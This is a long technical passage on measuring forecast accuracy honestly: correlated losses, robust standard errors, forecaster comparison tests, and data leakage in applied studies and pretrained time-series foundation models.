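The new interval takes a lot of computation. Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, put the cost at LK(K + 1)/2 fits for K folds and L random divisions, or 3,000 fits with five folds and 200 divisions. For some penalised regressions with squared loss, they replace all of these with one fit and some matrix algebra. The method extends a well-known shortcut for leaving out a single row:

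error when the row is left out = ordinary residual / (1 − h)

The value h measures how strongly the row's own outcome affects its fitted value. A residual of 8 with h = 0.2 becomes an error of 10. The scheme leaves out only one or two folds at a time, and the matrix version of this formula handles both cases.

The shortcut works for a penalty fixed in advance. If the company chose the penalty by tuning, the penalty would depend on the outcomes, and the formula would no longer describe the whole procedure. Each of the 3,000 fits would then become a search of 41 fits, like the one in the worked example, for a total of 123,000 fits.

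The scheme and the shortcut both assume independent rows, so neither can be used unchanged on a time series. Suppose losses were high during a two-year boom. Shuffling puts some boom months into every fold, which raises both the score in step 1 and the average in step 2. Their difference stays small however unusual the boom was, so the interval is too narrow. Step 4 also treats the losses in the left-out fold as independent. Forward splits would avoid the shuffling, but they would give the company only five squared differences to average, whereas random divisions provide a thousand or more.

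### Overlapping forecast errors

Losses from a time series can be correlated even when the forecasts are the best possible. Suppose demand is a random walk, so that each month's demand is last month's plus a new shock. The best forecast at any horizon is the current level, and the error of a three-month forecast is the sum of the next three shocks.

| Forecast origin | Shocks that make up the error | Correlation with the error from month 60 |
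|---|---|---|
| 60 | months 61, 62, 63 | 1 |
| 61 | months 62, 63, 64 | 2/3 |
| 62 | months 63, 64, 65 | 1/3 |
| 63 | months 64, 65, 66 | 0 |

Gogas notes that the errors of optimal h-step forecasts are correlated up to lag h − 1. For normally distributed errors, the correlation between squared-error losses is the square of the correlation between errors, so here it is 4/9 at lag one and 1/9 at lag two. Sixty such losses therefore carry about as much information as 29 independent ones.

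One-month forecasts don't overlap, but their losses can still be correlated if some years are more turbulent than others, if the model omits a lag that matters, or if it takes several months to adjust to a new level of demand. If ρₖ is the correlation between losses k months apart, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/n)ρₖ)

The effective sample size is the number of independent losses whose average would be as precise as the average of the n correlated losses. In a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), the simplest pattern, the correlations at lags 1, 2, 3 and so on are φ, φ², φ³ and so on, and the effective sample size is approximately n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ). With φ = 0.5, the average of 60 monthly losses is about as precise as the average of 60 × 0.5/1.5 = 20 independent ones. The correct standard error is therefore about √3, or 1.7, times the naive one, which treats the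 losses as independent.

| φ | Effective number of losses | Standard error relative to the naive one | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1.0 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 40 | 1.2 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1.7 | 32% |
| 0.8 | 7 | 3.0 | 55% |

With φ = 0.5, the company would need 180 test months, or fifteen years, to get the precision it might have thought it had with 60. For a simple regression on one series, this correlation is probably a bigger problem than shared training data. Shared training data would be the bigger problem for a model with hundreds of inputs and few rows, as in the simulations by Bates and colleagues.

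### Autocorrelation-robust standard errors

A robust standard error estimates the correlations from the losses themselves. If γₖ is the covariance between losses k months apart, then

standard error = √[(γ₀ + 2 Σₖ wₖγₖ) / n]

where the sum runs over lags 1 to M and the weights wₖ depend on the method. The simplest method gives every lag up to h − 1 a weight of 1 and ignores the rest, which is right if overlap is the only source of correlation. For one-month forecasts it makes no correction at all, so it would miss the correlation in the example with φ = 0.5. It can also produce a negative variance at longer horizons. The Newey–West method avoids negative variances with weights that decline steadily, wₖ = 1 − k/(M + 1), and it can include lags beyond h − 1.

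The modeller still has to choose M, the number of lags. Staněk uses a common rule, three quarters of the cube root of n, rounded down. For 60 months this gives two lags, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. When φ = 0.5, the standard error should be 1.7 times the naive one, but two lags would give only 1.35 times, even if the company knew the covariances exactly. More lags capture more of the correlation, but each adds another noisy covariance estimate from the same 60 numbers.

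The yearly block averages from the start of this section are a useful alternative. With φ = 0.5, the averages of neighbouring years have a correlation of only about 0.06, because most months in one year are far from most months in the next. Ignoring the shared training data, the standard error from five yearly averages would be about 6% too small. With the required t multiplier of 2.78, the interval would typically extend about 80% above and below the estimate. That is very wide, but it probably reflects how much we can learn from five years of correlated losses.

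### Comparing two forecasters

A company often has a narrower question, such as whether the tuned model beats a simple forecast that repeats last year's demand. The Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995, answers it with the monthly differences in loss,

dₜ = L(yₜ, ŷₜ of the first forecaster) − L(yₜ, ŷₜ of the second)

and divides their average by a robust standard error. If the two forecasters are equally accurate, the ratio follows roughly a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The test works with any loss function and does not need to know how either forecaster works. It does need the correlation between the differences to fade with time.

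Taking the difference between the two forecasters' losses removes much of the noise they share. If the losses have a correlation of 0.9, the average difference over 60 independent months has a standard deviation of about 8% of the true error. A 10% advantage would be only 1.2 times that standard deviation, which is not significant. If the differences follow an AR(1) pattern with φ = 0.5, the standard deviation rises to 14%, and even a 20% advantage would not be significant.

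The test also rejects too often in small samples. Staněk simulated one-step forecasts from two equally accurate models and tested at the 5% level. The test found a difference in 12.2% of cases with 10 forecasts, 7.0% with 50 and 5.9% with 100. A standard correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold multiplies the ratio by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

and compares it with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three-month forecasts this shrinks the ratio by 4% with 60 losses and by 21% with 12. Gogas builds the correction into 4Cast Lab, together with equal weights up to lag h − 1, so users with one-month forecasts should check separately whether the differences are correlated.

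Another test, by Ibragimov and Müller, compares block averages with a t distribution and needs no estimate of the correlations. With 10 forecasts in Staněk's simulation, it rejected the null hypothesis in 5.0% of cases. It used only two blocks, though, and was worse than the Diebold–Mariano test at detecting real differences.

Outer losses from nested validation suit these tests because the company wants to compare whole procedures, including the tuning. According to Staněk, Giacomini and White's theory for comparing procedures keeps the length of the training window fixed while the number of forecasts grows. A sliding window meets this condition, but an expanding one, strictly speaking, does not. The company should also choose the comparison in advance. Gogas simulated random-walk targets, for which no model could really beat a forecast of no change. Reporting the best of ten models on the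 test set still led to a false claim of success in 32% of the datasets.

### Using the training losses

The company could try to reduce the noise as well as measure it. Staněk's estimator uses the fact that a month's shock affects more than one loss. As the training window slides forward, months used to test one model are used to train the next, and an unusually hard month tends to produce a large loss in both testing and training.

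He illustrates the weights with a series of 20 periods. One model trains on periods 1 to 16 and forecasts periods 17 to 20, and a second trains on periods 5 to 20. Suppose the first model's test loss averages 130, and the second model's training loss over the same four periods averages 115. The first model's training loss over periods 13 to 16 averages 95. In a stationary series the two training losses should be equal on average, since both come from the last four periods of a training window. The difference of 20 therefore suggests that periods 17 to 20 happened to be hard to forecast. The estimator subtracts 79% of it, about 16, which lowers the error estimate from 130 to 114. It also makes smaller corrections of the same kind using earlier periods.

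The weights on training losses from the same position in the window add up to zero, so the optimism of training losses does not bias the estimate. Staněk proves that if the series is stationary, the ideal weights give the lowest variance possible for an unbiased weighted sum of the losses. In practice the weights depend on an estimated correlation, but errors in it make the estimate noisier without biasing it. In simulations with a one-lag model, the variance was about 0.4 times that of the usual forward estimate when a third of the series was reserved for testing, and about 0.1 times when a tenth was reserved.

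Gains on real data were much smaller. Staněk used 100,000 series from the M4 competition and two standard methods, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, with the form of each model selected automatically. The mean squared difference between estimated and later loss fell by 13.0% for exponential smoothing and 10.6% for ARIMA. Noise in the later losses hides part of the improvement, and he estimates the real gain at about twice those figures. For monthly series with both trend and seasonality, which most resemble the company's, the measured reductions were only 4.7% and 6.6%. Choosing between the two methods with this estimator gave the better one in 56.1% of cases, barely more than the 55.8% with the usual estimate.

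Most of the M4 series were not stationary, so the method evidently tolerates some trend. A change in the difficulty of forecasting is more worrying. If the last four periods were hard because the market had become permanently more volatile, the estimator would subtract most of the resulting increase in error as if it were due to chance, and the company would miss a warning it needed. The method is also less promising for very flexible models, because their training losses are close to zero in both easy and hard months.

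### Recombining one history

Financial analysts have tried to get a distribution of scores from a single history. In combinatorial purged cross-validation, which López de Prado proposed, the analyst divides the series into N consecutive groups and tests on every possible choice of k groups. Each time, the analyst trains a model on the remaining groups, with a purge gap and an embargo around the test groups. Every group is in the test set several times, and the analyst joins the results into "paths" that each cover the full series once.

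The 108 usable rows of the demand series could form nine yearly groups. Testing on two groups at a time gives 36 splits. Each year is a test year in eight of them, so the results form eight complete paths, and the company gets eight scores instead of the one it would get from forward validation's single path.

All eight paths contain the same 108 outcomes and differ only in the training data behind each forecast. For a twelve-lag regression, a rough calculation puts the standard deviation between paths at about 3% of the error. The average over 108 independent losses has a standard deviation of about 14%, but none of that variation appears between the paths because they share the same outcomes. Using the spread between paths as the uncertainty would therefore give an interval less than a quarter as wide as it should be. The spread is still a useful measure of how sensitive the model is to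 its training data. Most of the models also train on years after their test years, so the scores have the same weakness as two-sided splits when demand drifts.

Results from overlapping windows are also easy to mistake for independent replications. In *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*, Velichko and Mahmoud (2026) tested whether search data help predict the course of an epidemic, using 400-day windows that moved forward one day at a time. Neighbouring windows share 399 days. When an effect appears in 72% of the windows, they treat the figure as a measure of how persistent the effect was, not as a count of independent replications.

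Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu proposed a related calculation for trading strategies, the probability of backtest overfitting, which assesses the search for a good setting. The company would record the loss of each of its ten settings in each of the 60 test months and divide the months into ten blocks of six. There are 252 ways to choose five of the blocks. For each choice, the company would find the setting with the lowest loss in those five blocks and rank it against the other settings in the remaining five. The probability is the share of the 252 cases in which that setting ranks in the worse half in the remaining blocks.

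A high value is a warning that the best flat score is due in large part to luck, but a low value is weaker evidence than it appears because all 252 cases come from the same 60 months. With only two settings and many blocks, the value is approximately the two-sided p-value of a paired comparison that treats the blocks as independent. If the two settings are equally good, the value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so roughly one history in ten would give a reassuring value below 0.1.

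## Reports from applied forecasting

Forecasters can reach a different conclusion about the same model by changing how they test it. In *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón forecast PM10 pollution (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) in Elche, Spain, one to seven days ahead. They used 2,350 daily readings from one monitoring station.

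They compared three methods: XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees; SARIMA, a linear model of recent values and errors with a weekly cycle; and persistence, which repeats the last reading. They measured skill as 1 minus the ratio of the model's root mean squared error (RMSE) to that of persistence, so a skill of 0.2 means an RMSE 20% lower than that of persistence.

García Crespi and colleagues first tested XGBoost on a single fixed split, with training data from 2017 to 2022 and test data from 2023, and it had a skill of 0.23 to 0.30 at every horizon. They then moved the forecast origin forward month by month through 2020–2023, which gave 47 usable test months. XGBoost's average skill fell to −0.19 at one day, stayed close to zero at two to four days, and was 0.07 to 0.14 at five to seven days. SARIMA had positive skill throughout, from 0.03 at one day to 0.20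 at six, and beat XGBoost at every horizon.

Only the comparison between XGBoost and persistence at one day is shown to reverse, although the paper's title describes a reversal of rankings. There is no SARIMA result for the fixed split, so SARIMA may have been ahead there too.

### What changed between the two tests

The rolling test covered four years instead of one, including 2020, when the pandemic disrupted traffic. Its early models also had much less training data, which harms flexible models most. Many readings from before 2020 are missing, so the first XGBoost model probably had fewer than 700 training rows, compared with 1,645 in the fixed split.

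The averaging method apparently changed too. The rolling results seem to be averages of monthly skills, although the paper's pseudocode pools the errors before calculating skill. Suppose persistence has an RMSE of 4 in a calm month and 20 in a month of Saharan dust, and a model has 6 and 14. The monthly skills are −0.5 and 0.3, which average −0.1. Pooling the squared errors gives a skill of 0.25, so the same forecasts look worse than persistence by one calculation and much better by the other. XGBoost failed to beat persistence one day ahead in 34 of the 47 months, so it did struggle often, but the average may exaggerate how badly.

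Another difference is that the rolling test refitted XGBoost every month, whereas SARIMA kept its parameters and only took in new readings. New data can affect accuracy a great deal even without refitting. In an example from *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, repeating the last value of a monthly series gave an RMSE of 37.1 from a fixed origin and 31.2 when the last value was always up to date. Exponential smoothing scored 29.9, which is 19% better than the first benchmark but only 4% better than the second.

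Scoring the rolling XGBoost forecasts on 2023 alone would have kept the test year the same and shown the rough effect of monthly refitting. Refitting made little difference in the retail studies described earlier, so the additional years and the short training sets seem more likely causes of the drop.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of nesting either. García Crespi and colleagues chose SARIMA's lag structure once, using data from 2017–2019 that included none of the test months. They don't describe how they tuned XGBoost, so its scores may contain some selection bias.

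A single station can show that one fixed split may mislead, but not how often this happens, and the study includes no significance tests. With only a few datasets, it is also easy to select favorable results, even unintentionally. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Roque and others in which 46% of the compared models could each look like the best one, given a suitable choice of four test datasets.

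### Which data tuned the models

Readers often have to study a paper closely to tell whether its reported forecast error was measured on data not used for tuning. Two more papers show what to look for. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (Neupane, 2026) compares 24 forecasting set-ups on ESHED-38, a dataset of daily electricity use in 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines three models to forecast weekly COVID-19 cases in Ontario.

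| Study | Data used for tuning | Data behind the reported error | Separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| García Crespi and colleagues | SARIMA: 2017–2019; XGBoost: not described | 2023, or 47 months of 2020–2023 | Yes for SARIMA, unclear for XGBoost |
| Neupane | The 180 days before 24 June 2024 | The following 359 days | Yes, with one possible exception |
| Zou and colleagues | Rolling validation blocks, whose forecasts also set the ensemble weights | Apparently the same rolling forecasts | No separate test described |

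Neupane tuned LightGBM, another decision-tree method, with 25 trials on the 180-day window, then scored it from 48 weekly origins in the following year. This is the usual split into training, validation and test periods, with one round of tuning. The tuning window ran from late December to June, so it contained no autumn, yet the largest jump in error came when the heating season began. The scaled error of Neupane's main ensemble rose from 0.49 for forecasts issued on 24 November to 1.17 a week later. XGBoost, which he left at fixed settings, had a slightly lower error than the tuned LightGBM one week ahead (0.688 against 0.698).

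The possible exception is a change to the tree models' loss function. In an earlier run with squared loss, 57% of outcomes fell below what was supposed to be the median forecast, so Neupane switched to absolute loss, which lowered the figure to 51%. He seems to have seen results from the test year before making the switch. The correction is sensible and probably inflated the models' test results very little, but ten such changes would have turned the test year into a tuning set.

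Each set-up produced 54,720 forecasts, but they all cover the same 359 days, and the 38 homes share the same weather and holidays. Neupane's significance tests treat each home as a separate observation. They can show that one model was better across these homes in that year, but not that it would be better in another year.

Zou and colleagues tuned each of their three models inside rolling folds, which keeps the future out of training. The difficulty lies in the weights of the ensemble, whose forecast is

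ŷ = w₁ŷ₁ + w₂ŷ₂ + w₃ŷ₃

with weights that are non-negative and add up to one. They chose the weights that minimised the squared relative error of the rolling forecasts. A weight of one on a single model is among the options, so on those forecasts the ensemble can't have a higher squared relative error than the best of the three models, even if combining them is useless. They also chose separate weights for six horizons and four stages after a turning point in the epidemic. That makes 24 sets with two free weights each, or 48 numbers estimated from 190 weeks of data.

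The ensemble had the lowest error at every horizon. Zou and colleagues scored it with a different measure, a normalised absolute percentage error, so this result was not guaranteed, but a similar one would be likely even if the ensemble had no real advantage. They could have tested for a real advantage by choosing the weights at each origin from earlier forecasts only and scoring the weeks that followed. They also picked the turning points in retrospect, whereas a forecaster in the middle of an epidemic doesn't yet know that cases have peaked.

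### How much a leak lowers the reported error

The effect of a leak ranges from almost nothing to nearly half of the error. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* reports one of the largest effects, in an experiment on a simulated random walk, for which repeating the last value is the best possible forecast. The experiment compared that forecast with a model that used decomposition, as described earlier, over 50 origins and up to 20 steps ahead.

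| Forecast | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Last value repeated | 3.46 |
| Components computed once from the whole series | 3.12 |
| Components computed again at each origin | 5.65 |

The leak lowered the error by 45%. It made a model that was 63% worse than the simplest forecast look 10% better.

In contrast, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), which covers 2,047 datasets, found almost no effect from fitting a scaler on all the data before splitting. Those experiments used independent rows, and the differences were hard to distinguish from the effect of changing a random seed. The contrast makes sense because the mean of a thousand rows contains very little information about any one of them, while the slow component of a random walk shows where the series is heading.

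The drop in ten-fold error that Albelali and Ahmed found also varied with the forecast horizon. It was 20.5% for forecasts three days ahead, 19.3% for two days and only 3.7% for one day. The two-day figure is uncertain because the effect was 0.40 degrees, while the clean runs had a standard deviation of 0.47.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) measures the effect of known amounts of leakage, though in language models rather than time-series models. The experiment planted information about outcomes in models that answered yes-or-no forecasting questions. Their apparent accuracy rose steadily with the amount planted, and the reduction in squared error followed the formula b₀w(2 − w). This formula follows if b₀ is the squared error without a leak and the leaked knowledge moves each forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome, leaving (1 − w)² of the original error. For example,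 moving a forecast 10% of the way lowers its squared error by 19%. The reduction is largest where b₀ is large, so a leak in a demand forecast would mostly hide errors in the months that are hardest to forecast.

Poor benchmarks can mislead researchers as badly as data leakage. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* re-examines Autoformer, a neural network whose developers had tested it on exchange rates up to 720 days ahead. Its published mean squared error at that horizon was 1.447, while repeating the last known rate gives 0.817. The original comparison omitted this simple forecast, and at least eight later papers used the same dataset without adding it. Nested cross-validation would not have exposed the problem, because it can only rank the methods that researchers include.

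### Pretrained models

Time-series foundation models, such as Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai, create a leak that the company can't remove by rearranging its cross-validation loops. Developers train these models on huge collections of series, and users then apply them to new series without fitting them, which is called zero-shot forecasting. The company can keep months 61 to 72 out of its own training sets, but the developer may already have trained the model on them.

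Meyer and colleagues distinguish direct leakage, where the training data includes the test series itself, from indirect leakage, where it includes related series from the same dates. They traced the data behind 22 published models and found 401 datasets, of which only 6% had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. Overlaps are hard to spot because people rename, rescale and resample datasets. One well-known electricity dataset appears as "Electricity" in two collections and as "ECL" in a third.

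A company that has never published its demand data has little reason to worry about direct leakage, but indirect leakage is harder to rule out, because a model trained on public retail series could have learned when the last boom began and ended. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz in which a model forecast metro ridership in Madrid without having been trained on any metro data. Its mean absolute error was 439 when the bus, road and train series in its training data stopped before the test period, and 43% lower, at 248, when they continued through it.

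Those series were all closely related, so Meyer and colleagues also tested a more mixed training set. They trained a small neural network on 484 series, including seven stock indices but not the S&P 500, and used it to forecast the S&P 500 through the crash of early 2020. In one version the seven indices ended in December 2019, and in the other they ran to December 2020, overlapping the forecast period. Up to 1 May, the average absolute error was about 217 without the overlap and 190 with it, a 12% reduction. After that date the errors were almost equal. The overlap helped in eight of ten runs, but the runs differed only in their random seeds, so this is still evidence from a single crash.

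Direct leakage had a smaller effect in the most careful measurement so far. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) compared 299 stretches of daily rainfall that were in Chronos's training files with 300 from nearby gauges that were not. Chronos did slightly worse on the rainfall in its training files. Five other models, whose published training data don't list these gauges, also did worse on the same stretches, so those gauges were probably harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, the researchers concluded that any advantage from having trained on the rainfall was below about 5% or 6% of the model's loss. The study could reliably have detected only an advantage of 11.5% or more.

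Yang and colleagues added copies of rainfall records to training data to test how many times a model must see a record before it forecasts that record noticeably better. Most of the models needed between 8 and 80 exposures, and Moirai showed no effect after 320. They estimated that Chronos's original training had covered each day of the rainfall records only about once.

These results are compatible with the Madrid and stock-market experiments. Both groups of gauges recorded many of the same storms, so comparing them leaves out most indirect leakage. Direct leakage can also matter more in other settings. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aksu and others, who retrained Moirai without a benchmark's training data. The original Moirai had scored better than the retrained version on most of the affected datasets.

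The choice of error measure can also hide an effect. About 73% of the days were dry, so the median forecast was usually zero. On at least 97% of the stretches, the smallest Chronos model had exactly the same scaled absolute error as each of the larger models, which were up to 35 times its size. Yang and colleagues therefore used Chronos's training loss instead.

Detecting leakage after the fact is unreliable. The obvious sign is an unusually low loss, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that this often means only that a series is smooth or that the model generalises well. *fev-bench* (2025), a public benchmark, relies on developers to report overlaps and replaces the affected scores with imputed ones. After excluding a version of Moirai with too many overlaps, the benchmark's creators removed the ten tasks that at least one developer had flagged,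 and the ranking didn't change. This check reveals little about how much leakage lowered the measured errors, and it can't find overlaps that nobody reported.

### Test data from after training

Meyer and colleagues propose testing only on data from after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. This rules out both kinds of leakage. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran such a test on thirteen forecasting methods in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*. Their forecast origin was 1 January 2026, after the release of every pretrained model they used. The table gives the lowest mean absolute scaled error in each category.

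| Data | Classical methods | Models trained on the dataset | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.689 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.499 | 1.202 | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.620 |
| Weather, hourly | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 |
| Air quality, hourly | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 |
| Electricity, hourly | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 |
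| Exchange rates, daily | 2.405 | 2.539 | 2.390 |

Pretrained models had the best average rank on five of the seven groups of series, and a classical method had the best on electricity. On exchange rates, no method was distinguishable from the others. On weekly page views, the best pretrained model had an error 28% lower than the best classical method, but only 11% lower than a neural network trained on the same data. On air quality, the lead over such a network was less than 1%.

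The largest gains came on Wikipedia data, which make up most of TimesFM's training data. TimesFM's lead over Chronos was also larger on Wikipedia (0.53 ranks) than elsewhere (0.09). Moghadasi and Ghaderi infer that a later test date prevents a model from having memorised the test period but does not remove its familiarity with that kind of series. The evidence is an association in one domain, and they call the effect modest. Familiarity helps anyone forecasting Wikipedia traffic, but the result could mislead a company that takes it as a sign of how well the model will forecast demand for spare parts.

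The main weakness of recent test data is that there is little of it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had to shorten their monthly horizon from 18 months to eight, and they used a single origin for each group of series, so one unusual January could affect hundreds of series. Conditions may also have changed since the training data ended. In the rainfall study, Chronos's loss was about 8% lower on data from after its release than on older data from the same gauges, because rainfall in the later period was easier to forecast. A comparison of the two periods would therefore have mostly reflected this change in difficulty, not leakage.

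Suppose a pretrained model was released at the end of month 108 of the demand series. Only the last of the company's five outer test blocks is then certain to be later than the model's training data, and its twelve months of losses give a very noisy estimate. The inner loop for that block still validates on months 85 to 108, so the pretrained model might be selected because data from those months leaked into its training.

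In live forecasting, the forecaster records each forecast before the outcome exists, so the model cannot have seen the outcome. The M6 competition did this with the prices of financial assets. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that the benchmarks fev-bench and TIME still run offline, although TIME is built on fresh data. *fev-bench* points out that live tests mean waiting months for results. Keeping test data secret is an alternative, but it requires limits on how often developers may submit forecasts and prevents them from seeing which series their model gets wrong.

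The company is in a better position than a public benchmark, since it has to forecast every month anyway. It can run the pretrained model alongside its current method from month 121 and save both sets of forecasts. It should keep the same version of the model throughout, because if the supplier replaces the model halfway through the year, the twelve recorded losses will come from two different models.
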